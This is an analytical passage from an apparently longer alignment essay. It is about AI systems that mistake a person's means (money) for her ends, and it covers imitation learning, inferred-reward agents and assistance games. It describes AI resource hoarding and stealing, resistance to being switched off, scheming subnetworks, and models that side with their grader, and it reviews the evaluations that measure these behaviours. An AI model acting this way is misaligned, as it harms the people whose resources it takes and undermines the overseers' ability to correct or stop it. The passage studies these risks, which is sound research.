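A variation on the Alice example shows how much losing a time limit can matter. Suppose she puts one unit into a fund that grows by 20 per cent a year, and her plan ends in five years. Each year of waiting multiplies the money by 1.2 and discounts the enjoyment by 0.9, so the unit becomes 1.08 times as valuable to her. She therefore waits until the last year and spends everything then. A planner with the same reward and discount factor but no last year never spends anything, because waiting one more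 year is always better. Its unit grows to 38 after 20 years and to about 9,100 after 50.

This planner has not misread what Alice wants. It assigns no reward to money itself but still hoards it forever, so the fault lies entirely in how it plans. Both planners leave the fund alone for the first few years, so a record of only those years is consistent with either one.

Krueger offers three counter-arguments himself. The person may have information that the learner lacks, in which case the learner's solution may look very different from hers. The mistakes may be fairly harmless. Designers could also restrict the model so that it cannot arrive at anything like planning. He says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

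Other researchers replied that the evidence would rule out the dangerous planners. A learner might consider, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the person pursues it with superhuman skill. Such a person would do things that nobody in the record does, such as taking over the laboratory, so the learner would drop all these hypotheses at once. It might keep the hypothesis that the person plans like a human towards a slightly different goal, but that seems much less dangerous. Krueger thought this was a very good argument, but he was picturing a neural network, which might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits and shortcuts. It could be dangerous in the period between.

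That period matters most for a system that acts while it is still learning. If a clone acts only after training, its designers need to know whether it trained long enough and whether the record showed the limits. A record of only Alice's first years with the fund would not show them, however long the clone trained.

### Why an extinction-causing imitator would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including Krueger's, and reject them all. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and they expect that an advanced imitator will probably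 imitate people well.

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry in terms of simplicity. Acting optimally is often a simpler idea than acting as a human would, so the imitator might explain some human actions as optimal. In similar situations it would then act optimally, which for many goals would mean taking control of all available resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that human actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones in this sense. People may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper or put enormous effort into making smaller computer chips, but they don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed.

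It also wouldn't help the imitator to use the optimal explanation only occasionally. A predictor has to account for its whole dataset, and a model in which people act optimally in three special contexts and like ordinary people everywhere else would be "curiously cumbersome". A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this objection, but humans would struggle to assemble one because they generally cannot recognise such actions.

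A few examples of people spending their savings can outweigh a learner's initial preference for a simpler explanation of human behaviour. Suppose the learner halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, and that planning without a limit takes 10 fewer bits to describe than planning with one. The hypothesis that people plan without a limit then starts out about 1,000 times as probable as the alternative. Suppose also that the chance of a person ever spending her savings is 1 per cent under the first hypothesis and nearly 100 per cent under the second. Observing one person who spends them cuts the ratio to about 10 to 1, and observing a second reverses it. Any large collection of human behaviour contains millions of such people.

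But the calculation works only if the record includes someone who reaches her limit. Cohen and Hutter argue against an imitator that plans optimally, whereas Krueger's example requires only that one limit is missing. The planner that never withdraws its money from the fund does nothing unusual in its first four years. Cohen and Hutter's answer is therefore strong for models trained on a wide range of human behaviour, but weak for a clone trained on a few people over a short time.

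Another of the six arguments comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a system able to simulate human means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such human reasoning is rather lazy, and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A clone might compute how Alice would get a boat, but it uses the answer to predict her next action. If its designer has connected that prediction to a real bank account, part of the plan does get carried out, but it is still the sort of plan Alice would make, on her scale.

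Cohen and Hutter also consider a scenario adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, in which part of the network has its own goal and imitates well during training so that it can pursue that goal afterwards. They object that the original examples concern reinforcement learning. They also expect training to gradually remove such a part, because its scheming doesn't make the predictions more accurate. They admit that this second argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on how the network is built.

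### Extinction and ordinary greed

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction, and its main premise does not apply to gathering resources. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but many people have become rich and some have become very powerful. An AI that spent forty years building a fortune could therefore be an excellent imitation of one of them.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a critic accepted its conclusion but disputed its premise. He argued that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so the fact that nobody has done it tells us little about what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that extra money matters less and less to people who already have plenty. He thought someone who received $10 million would have little wish to take risks to reach $10 trillion. The critic, who had no data either, said he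 would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without other people's consent, given the chance.

Cloning would not settle the matter either, because it reproduces how often people do things in situations they have faced, and nobody has faced that one. The clone would have to extrapolate from what people do with smaller sums, and some people stop when they have enough while others never do. The critic himself expected imitators to be safe because they would not be very powerful. That protection disappears if they gain power, but human motives would remain if the imitators had really copied them.

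The choice of demonstrators also matters. Another commenter observed that some people want human extinction, or the death of a large part of humanity. An AI that faithfully imitated them would not be safe.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The clone trained on Alice's saving years could have avoided its mistake by asking her what to do in year 3. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that does this and proved limits on how far it can depart from its demonstrator. Earlier formal work assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Their imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never restarts.

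It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of all models that are at least as likely as it is, where $\alpha$ is a small number chosen by the designer. For each action $a$, given the history $h$, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading model $\pi'$ gives to it:

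$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\alpha}_{h}} \pi'(a \mid h), \qquad \theta_q(h) = 1 - \sum_{a} \pi^{i}(a \mid h)$$

Here $\Pi^{\alpha}_{h}$ is the set of leading models. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder, $\theta_q$, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose the imitator has two models of Alice, "always saves" and "saves until she can afford the boat, then buys it". In years 1 and 2 both models give saving a probability of 1, so the imitator saves without asking. In year 3 each action has a probability of 0 under one of the models, so both minimums are 0 and the imitator is certain to ask. Alice buys the boat, which rules out "always saves" for good. The misreading lasted two years without changing what the imitator did.

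As long as the true model stays among the leading ones, the imitator's own probability of any action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Asking her can add at most the same amount again, so no action becomes more than twice as likely at any one step. Repeated doubling would soon make this useless, which is why the imitator has to ask less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_q(h_1)^3 + \theta_q(h_2)^3 + \theta_q(h_3)^3 + \cdots\big] \;\leq\; \frac{12\,n}{\alpha^3}\left(1 + \frac{2}{w}\right)$$

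where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $n$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior probability of the true model. The imitator may go on asking forever, but ever more rarely. They then show that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the imitator can't make it likely, provided that the true model stays among the leading ones. The probability that it stays there is at least $1 - \alpha/w$.

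The result depends on three conditions. The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$ exactly. Neither the environment nor the demonstrator may treat an action differently because the imitator chose it. A bank that refuses to deal with AI systems would violate this last condition.

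The imitator does not always need to ask many questions. In a simulation, it stood in for a travel agent who passes on the restaurant tastes of three fussy clients. It chose among about half a million models of her and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5 per cent of the time. No client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. With equal prior probabilities for all the models, its upper bound for this example is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, too high to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The bound on unlikely events is also loose, because it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's original probability. The theorems prove that a cautious imitator of this kind is possible in principle, and the simulation suggests that it can do much better than the bounds guarantee.

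Ordinary behavioural cloning lacks this caution, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Even the cautious imitator is only as restrained as the person it copies. If Alice were a miser, the imitator would learn to hoard and gradually stop asking her about it.

### Many copies and further training

A clone that keeps to its demonstrators' amounts and methods can gather only so much. Even the simple clone that went wrong in year 3 never looked for a second income, because nothing in its record resembled doing so.

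A large number of clones can remove this limit even if each one behaves as before. Among a million clones of the 100 savers described above, about 50,000 become hoarders. In year 20, each hoarder has 20 units, while the other 950,000 clones have bought their boats and have 1 unit each. The hoarders then hold 51 per cent of all the money, although they make up only 5 per cent of the clones. If they pooled their savings, or if one company owned all their accounts, somebody would control a million units, far more than any sum in the record. Comparing one clone with one human would not reveal this, because each clone would only have done what a person had done before.

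Further training can remove the limit for a single system. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a leading language model, they add a penalty for straying too far from the predictor that the model started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably keep an agent within the limits of the people whom the predictor imitates. For example, if the predictor has learned that Alice buys the boat in year 3 with a probability of 0.999, the penalty for keeping the money is log(0.999/0.001) = 6.9 higher than the penalty for buying. A predictor that has seen only her saving years might give each action a probability of one half. The two penalties are then equal, so even a small reward for a larger balance makes the agent more likely to hoard.

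## What an agent does when it takes the inferred reward as its own

Unlike a clone, an agent that maximises a reward has no example to stay close to. If the agent infers the reward from watching a person and then puts itself in her place, a mistake about why she wants money gives the agent a reason to get money for itself. Of the three arrangements, this one leads most directly from the misreading to the AI seeking power.

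### Two AIs on the same income

Suppose two AIs each earn 1 unit of money a year and have their own bank accounts. One, the boat buyer, has adopted Alice's true reward, which gives no reward for money in the bank. The other, the hoarder, has adopted a misread version that also gives it a reward of 1 a year for every unit it keeps in its account. Both discount future reward by 0.9 a year, as Alice does.

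The hoarder gets a reward of 1 every year for each unit it keeps, which adds up to 10 if it never spends the unit. Spending the unit on ordinary things brings a reward of 1. A boat would bring 10 but use up 3 units, which would bring 30 if kept, so the hoarder never buys anything.

| Year | Boat buyer: money in hand | Boat buyer: value | Hoarder: money in hand | Hoarder: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
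| 1 | 1 | 15.39 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 17.10 | 2 | 110 |
| 3 | 3 | 19.00 | 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.00 | 4 | 130 |
| 20 | 1 | 10.00 | 20 | 290 |

The boat buyer gathers 3 units, spends them and stops saving, while the hoarder never stops. The value columns also show what each AI would lose if somebody switched it off that year. The two rewards have no common scale, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. From year 4 the boat buyer's loss stays at 10, while the hoarder's rises by 10 every year, so the hoarder's reason to resist being switched off grows with its balance.

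A weaker misreading, such as 0.05 a year for each unit, would do no harm here, because the AI's best plan would still be to buy the boat and then spend.

The boat buyer wants more money too. It stops at 3 units only because its income is fixed. If it could earn 5 units a year, it would, because each extra unit it spends is worth 1 to it. It would also lose something if it were switched off. So an AI that has inferred Alice's reward correctly can still have reasons to get richer and keep running.

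### Resources as a means to almost anything

These reasons are an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the idea prominent in 2008 and 2012. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, has resources and is well informed. So even without knowing an agent's final goal, an observer could predict that it will want these things, whether or not it has misread anyone.

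Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the idea. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it leaves open everything the other does and more. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing capacity may come close to widening the range in this way, because they help with nearly any aim, though Tarsney admits that the comparison requires quite a bit of idealisation.

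Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one will choose the first option, because ruling out that outcome guarantees success, while the second option would succeed only 11 times in 12. An agent that is content with just one outcome will choose the second, because a 1 in 4 chance is better than 1 in 9. Prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

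Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it until humanity permanently loses control. As an example, he says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

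Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and others published in 2021, which shows that under most reward functions, in a special sense of "most", an agent does better by keeping more options open. An agent that has shut down has no options left. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where an agent can count sheep forever but which it can never leave. If agents favour whatever offers the most options, most of them would enter the network, and designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that counting sheep is much like being shut down, the number of options does not reliably predict its choices. He adds that training does not pick an agent's goals at random, so what most possible rewards favour is weak evidence of what a trained agent will do.

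Other philosophers have raised narrower objections. As Thorstad reports, Dmitri Gallow agrees that agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humans could remove some of those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. If the boat buyer stopped wanting a boat, it would not be failing to serve any goal it still had, so it would have made no mistake about means. Their objection is about protecting goals and does not directly address gathering resources.

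None of this shows that a capable agent would leave resources alone, and Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. But the critics are right that predicting how far an agent will go to get resources requires knowing something about its goals and how it acquired them.

### What the misreading adds

The misreading supplies part of that knowledge. An observer who knows that the hoarder's reward rises with its own balance already knows that it wants money, and doesn't have to infer this from an argument about random goals.

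If all the shops closed for good, money would be useless and the boat buyer would have no reason to keep earning it, but the hoarder would carry on. The hoarder also has the usual instrumental reasons to gain influence and computing capacity and to stay in operation, because these help it get more money.

Thorstad's point about scruples still applies, since an AI that adopts a person's reward may adopt her scruples too. Suppose the learned reward correctly includes a penalty of 100 for stealing, and that Alice, like most people, runs out of things to enjoy, so spending more than 5 units a year adds nothing. Once the boat buyer has its boat, it could raise its yearly enjoyment only from 1 to 5, however much it stole. That is worth 40 in total, so it never steals. Each stolen unit is worth 10 to the hoarder, so it steals as soon as it can take more than 10 units. Both AIs learned the same scruple,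 but only the hoarder's reward for money can grow large enough to outweigh it. Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

The example assumes that the hoarder's reward grows without limit. A learned reward might instead level off at 100 units, and an AI that adopted it would have no reason to acquire more. But records of ordinary savers contain almost no information about how to score a million units, so the learned reward could happen to be too high for such sums. An optimiser would then have a reason to seek them, whereas a clone would reach them only by drifting there.

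### How a small error can replace the goal

In Alice's case the misreading had to be fairly large before it changed anything. Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which a slight misreading is enough. The states are called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, and their rewards are 0, −1 and a large number $M$. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, from which it always returns to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

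Let $M$ be 20 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It therefore collects 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, which agrees with the general formula for the best possible average:

$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.19}{1.02} \approx 0.186$$

Now suppose the learned reward, called the proxy, is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20 = 1$ instead of −1.

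| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving on to the terminal goal | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stays at the instrumental goal, where it keeps incurring a penalty, and never reaches the terminal goal. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest that any policy can get in this environment. The proxy still rewards the terminal goal 20 times as much as the instrumental one, but the agent can reach the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps, while it can be at the instrumental goal on every step. Any proxy reward above about 0.198 at the instrumental goal, or 1 per cent of $M$, would keep the agent there.

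Marklund and colleagues prove two results about this example. Theorem 1 concerns slight conflation, where the learned reward is mostly true reward with a small share $\beta$ of value mixed in. For any minimum share, however small, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantee that every policy optimal for the learned reward averages −1 in true reward. They show that $\varepsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$ are sufficient. For a share of 0.1, that means an $M$ above 900.

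Those bounds are conservative. When $M$ is 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, their formulas give a switch at a $\beta$ of about 0.061. An agent that optimises the learned reward behaves exactly as the human would like below that value and as badly as possible just above it, with no gradual decline to warn a designer that the learned reward is getting worse.

Theorem 3 concerns a learner that has taken value for reward completely, as the standard method does when people compare single steps. An agent that optimises the result averages −1 whenever

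$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.01. The trip is worth making only if the terminal goal is worth more than 1, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, the theorem covers practically every version of the example in which the goal is worth pursuing.

Two properties of an environment make an agent this sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
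- Other states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but they bring rewards well below average.

Money fits this description well. People buy a house or a boat only a few times in their lives, but they can have money in the bank every day. Having it there usually brings little enjoyment by itself. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these properties, though they have proved it only for the three-state example.

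### Getting stuck and getting richer

The agent in that example stays at the means and never reaches the end, but it doesn't accumulate anything. The same can happen with money. At a conflation of 0.5, the reward learned from Alice gave 8.55 for a year with 2 units, 14.50 for the year in which she buys the boat and 5.50 for each year after that. An AI that adopts this reward can keep its balance at exactly 2 by spending each year's income. Doing so forever is worth 85.5, compared with 66.2 for buying the boat, so the AI would stay one unit short of the boat's price and never buy it.

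Whether the AI would then try to get richer depends on how the learned reward scores balances larger than any Alice had. If the score keeps rising with each additional unit, the AI hoards money. If the score levels off, the AI keeps a modest sum forever, which is useless but isn't power-seeking. The misreading therefore leads to power-seeking only if the learned reward treats money as an end and keeps rising with the amount.

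In the three-state example, the instrumental goal could be a state in which either the AI or Alice has money, and the arithmetic would be the same. An assistant that works for Alice could therefore also pursue means endlessly, but on her behalf. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI learned its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts, it might score these short successes as ends. It could then repeat them forever, since a cured patient would no longer need treatment. The patient would not get better, even though the AI would gain no resources of its own.

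### The ladder, the keys and the off switch

Trained agents have got stuck in this way. As Marklund and colleagues recount, Borja Ibarz and others trained agents in 2018 to play Atari video games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward gave points for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for completion only once, but it could stay on the ladder for any length of time. (Van Roy's 2025 lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, credit the same example to 2017 experiments by Christiano and others.) In *Private Eye*, an agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

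These old game-playing agents show that a learned reward can leave an agent stuck pursuing a means, but neither accumulated anything. An agent in an experiment Thorstad cites came closer to hoarding. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, but in environments with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The reward was correct and nobody had misread a person, but the agent had learned to pursue the means. So hoarding alone doesn't show that an AI's reward was wrong. Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

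Marklund and colleagues also suggest a new reason why an AI might avoid being switched off. The usual argument is that staying on is a means to the AI's goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Marklund and colleagues consider a person whose terminal goal is for the AI to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then means to her goal, and a learner that confuses means with ends will assign reward to the steps themselves. An AI that optimises this reward may keep preparing to shut down without ever doing it.

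Suppose that shutting down brings a reward of 20 once, and each step of preparation brings 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, preparing forever is worth 10, so the AI shuts down. With a factor of 0.99, preparing forever is worth 100, so the AI never shuts down. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, although strictly speaking the AI stays on to collect the reward for preparing. They present this as a possible mechanism and did not test it.

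### Language models combine the arrangements

In a language model, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are cloning on a very large scale, and they score the model only on text that somebody has supplied. Reinforcement learning works quite differently. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, the objective in *Select and Improve* (2026) is

$$\max_\pi \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

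Here the model produces its own responses, and the reward function $R$ scores them. A response that no person gave can be favored if it scores well.

*Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in RLHF, $R$ is a reward model fitted to people's rankings of answers. The misreading could enter during that fitting. Suppose people compare two recordings of an AI agent running a small online shop and prefer the one in which the shop ends up with more cash, because they expect the cash to pay for new stock. The standard method would attribute their preference to the cash itself, and reinforcement learning would then train the agent to pile up cash. The agent would hoard it for the shop's owner if the account is hers, or for itself if the developer has given it a budget of its own.

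Thorstad is fairly hopeful about language models because they understand human aims. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do with real accounts over thousands of steps. Understanding also offers limited protection against a misread reward. The shop's agent could know that the owner wants cash for new stock and still learn to hoard the cash, because the reward model rewards hoarding.

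A language model may or may not come to pursue its training reward as a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models that try to satisfy the grader, the system that scores them during training. Such a model is normally hard to tell from one that pursues the intended goal, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained models on made-up documents to make them believe that the grader rewards behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want, then measured which of the two each model followed.

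The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model. Wanting a high score from a grader is different from adopting Alice's reward and wanting money, but the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to pursue a reward against its developers' intentions.

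### Comparing imitation-trained and reward-trained models

If optimising a reward makes an AI more inclined to seek power than imitation does, models trained in the two ways might behave differently. MACHIAVELLI, an early test of such behaviour published by Alexander Pan and others in 2023, uses text-based adventure games to measure how far agents that pursue points also seek power or behave unethically. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and others asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception.

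Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 tasks to one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. Versions of this model from each training stage are public, so the study could compare training methods without also comparing different companies' models. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics or coding.

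In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It has to describe how it would handle them, including any steps people might not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5.

| Point in training | Answers counted as instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
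|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate was lowest at the end of reinforcement learning, at less than half its level after supervised fine-tuning. Three tasks had become instrumental by then and 13 had stopped being so. If each of these 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The rise after DPO is less certain. 18 tasks became instrumental and 8 stopped being so, a split that chance would produce about 8 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to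 22.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test the larger model between those two points.

The exact percentages depend a good deal on the judge. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on about 69 per cent of the answers on average. Agreement was only 55 per cent at step 200, where the rate peaked, and 88 per cent at the end, so the final drop is more reliable than the peak. The experiment also capped every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer. If it did so here, the cap may have cut off some answers from later in training before they reached a plan, which could account for part of the drop.

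Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct answers in mathematics or coding gives a model little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. They also point out that the model may only have become less likely to express reasoning about doing either, while its underlying goals stayed the same. Their result is evidence that more reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to more power-seeking, at least for this kind of reward and this family of models.

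None of these studies isolates the effect of a learner mistaking a person's means for her ends. They compare training methods or trade-offs between points and conduct. The reinforcement learning that Alparslan and colleagues studied used an automatic check, so there was no human motive to misread at that stage. The study's six categories do not include gathering money or other resources as such, although hacking and self-copying come close.

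To test this directly, researchers could fit two reward functions to the same human comparisons, one with the standard formula and one with the formula that separates reward from value. They could then train a copy of a model on each reward function and give both copies accounts to manage. With everything else the same, any difference in how much the copies accumulate would come from treating means as ends. Repeating the test with accounts that belong to a user would show how much it matters who owns the accounts.

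## What an assistant does when it optimises the inferred reward for the human

An assistant that wrongly believes Alice loves money will try to make her rich, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake but adopts her reward as its own will try to get rich itself. The assistant gains only from what reaches Alice, so it usually has a reason to hand money over. There are exceptions, and in some of them the assistant's own holdings grow for decades.

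### The game in symbols

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game by listing its parts:

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. The reward parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants, and $\Theta$ contains all its possible values. The human and the robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and discount it by $\gamma$.

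The game begins by drawing a state and a $\theta$ at random from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both observe the state, act, and see the other's action. For Alice, $\theta$ could be the reward $m$ she gets for each unit she carries over to the next year.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for $\theta$, so the robot can forget everything else. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that updating those probabilities requires knowing the human's entire policy, because the robot must know how likely each action would have been under each $\theta$. If Alice would normally hint about boats when she wanted one, then saving without hinting is evidence that she doesn't want one.

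Such games are hard to solve, but some learning algorithms for them now have proven guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It compares the pair's total reward with about 63 per cent (exactly $1 - 1/e$) of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ at most, or as $T^{1/2}$ if both players can consult the same random numbers. Leaving out constants, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The human has to follow an algorithm too, which Alice may be unwilling to do.

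### Paperclips, staples and their owner

The office-supplies example from the 2016 paper is small enough to work through. A human wants paperclips and staples in some proportion, and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips. The reward for making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta) q$$

The human acts first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every $\theta$ equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples if $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. The robot then knows which third of the range $\theta$ lies in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will get no more evidence about $\theta$ should act as if $\theta$ were the average of the values it still considers possible.

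| The human makes | Average $\theta$ | Reward for 90 staples | Reward for 50 of each | Reward for 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| 1 of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

The human can do better by considering what the robot will infer from her choice. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her, compared with 1 for one of each. But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she simply chose what she values most will make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

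The robot ends up with no stationery in any of these cases because the state counts only the paperclips and staples that the human owns. The reward formula includes the number of items made but not who gets them. If a designer added counts for the robot's own stock and an action for keeping what it made, the same formula would give as much reward for 90 staples in the robot's cupboard as for 90 in the human's.

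In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant can carry blocks, and the game's state records what each player holds. But the reward depends only on the building. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and each wrong one earns −1, so a block in any player's inventory adds nothing to the reward. The assistant put its effort into the house. With a simulated human player, it built 27 per cent of the goal structure and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158.

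The design of that game also rules out the misreading. It has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, but all of them are buildings, so the assistant could not conclude that the player loves owning blocks even if she spent all day collecting them. An assistant for ordinary life would need a much wider range of possible goals, probably including a love of money.

### What a misread Alice receives

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice gets a reward of 1 a year for each unit of money in the bank, and a 20 per cent chance that she gets nothing from it. It expects no further evidence. By the averaging rule, it acts as if each unit were worth 0.8 a year to her. At her discount factor of 0.9, a unit she keeps forever is then worth 8 and a unit she spends is worth 1, so the assistant favours her keeping everything.

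Being unsure whether Alice cares about money for itself gives only limited protection. The assistant would prefer that she hoard her everyday income if it thought the probability that she does was above 10 per cent, and that she go without the boat if it thought the probability was above one third. An assistant that is 85 per cent sure she doesn't would therefore still favour hoarding, because the reward would be so large if she did. A smaller supposed reward, such as 0.05 a year for each unit, would not have this effect at any probability.

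Alice does quite well at first, even if the assistant misreads why she wants money. It gives her its earnings and she gets her boat a year early, as she would with an assistant that understood her perfectly. After that, the assistant that understands her helps her look after the boat, while the one that misreads her keeps seeking more money to put in her account. She may find this tiresome, but she is free to spend the money.

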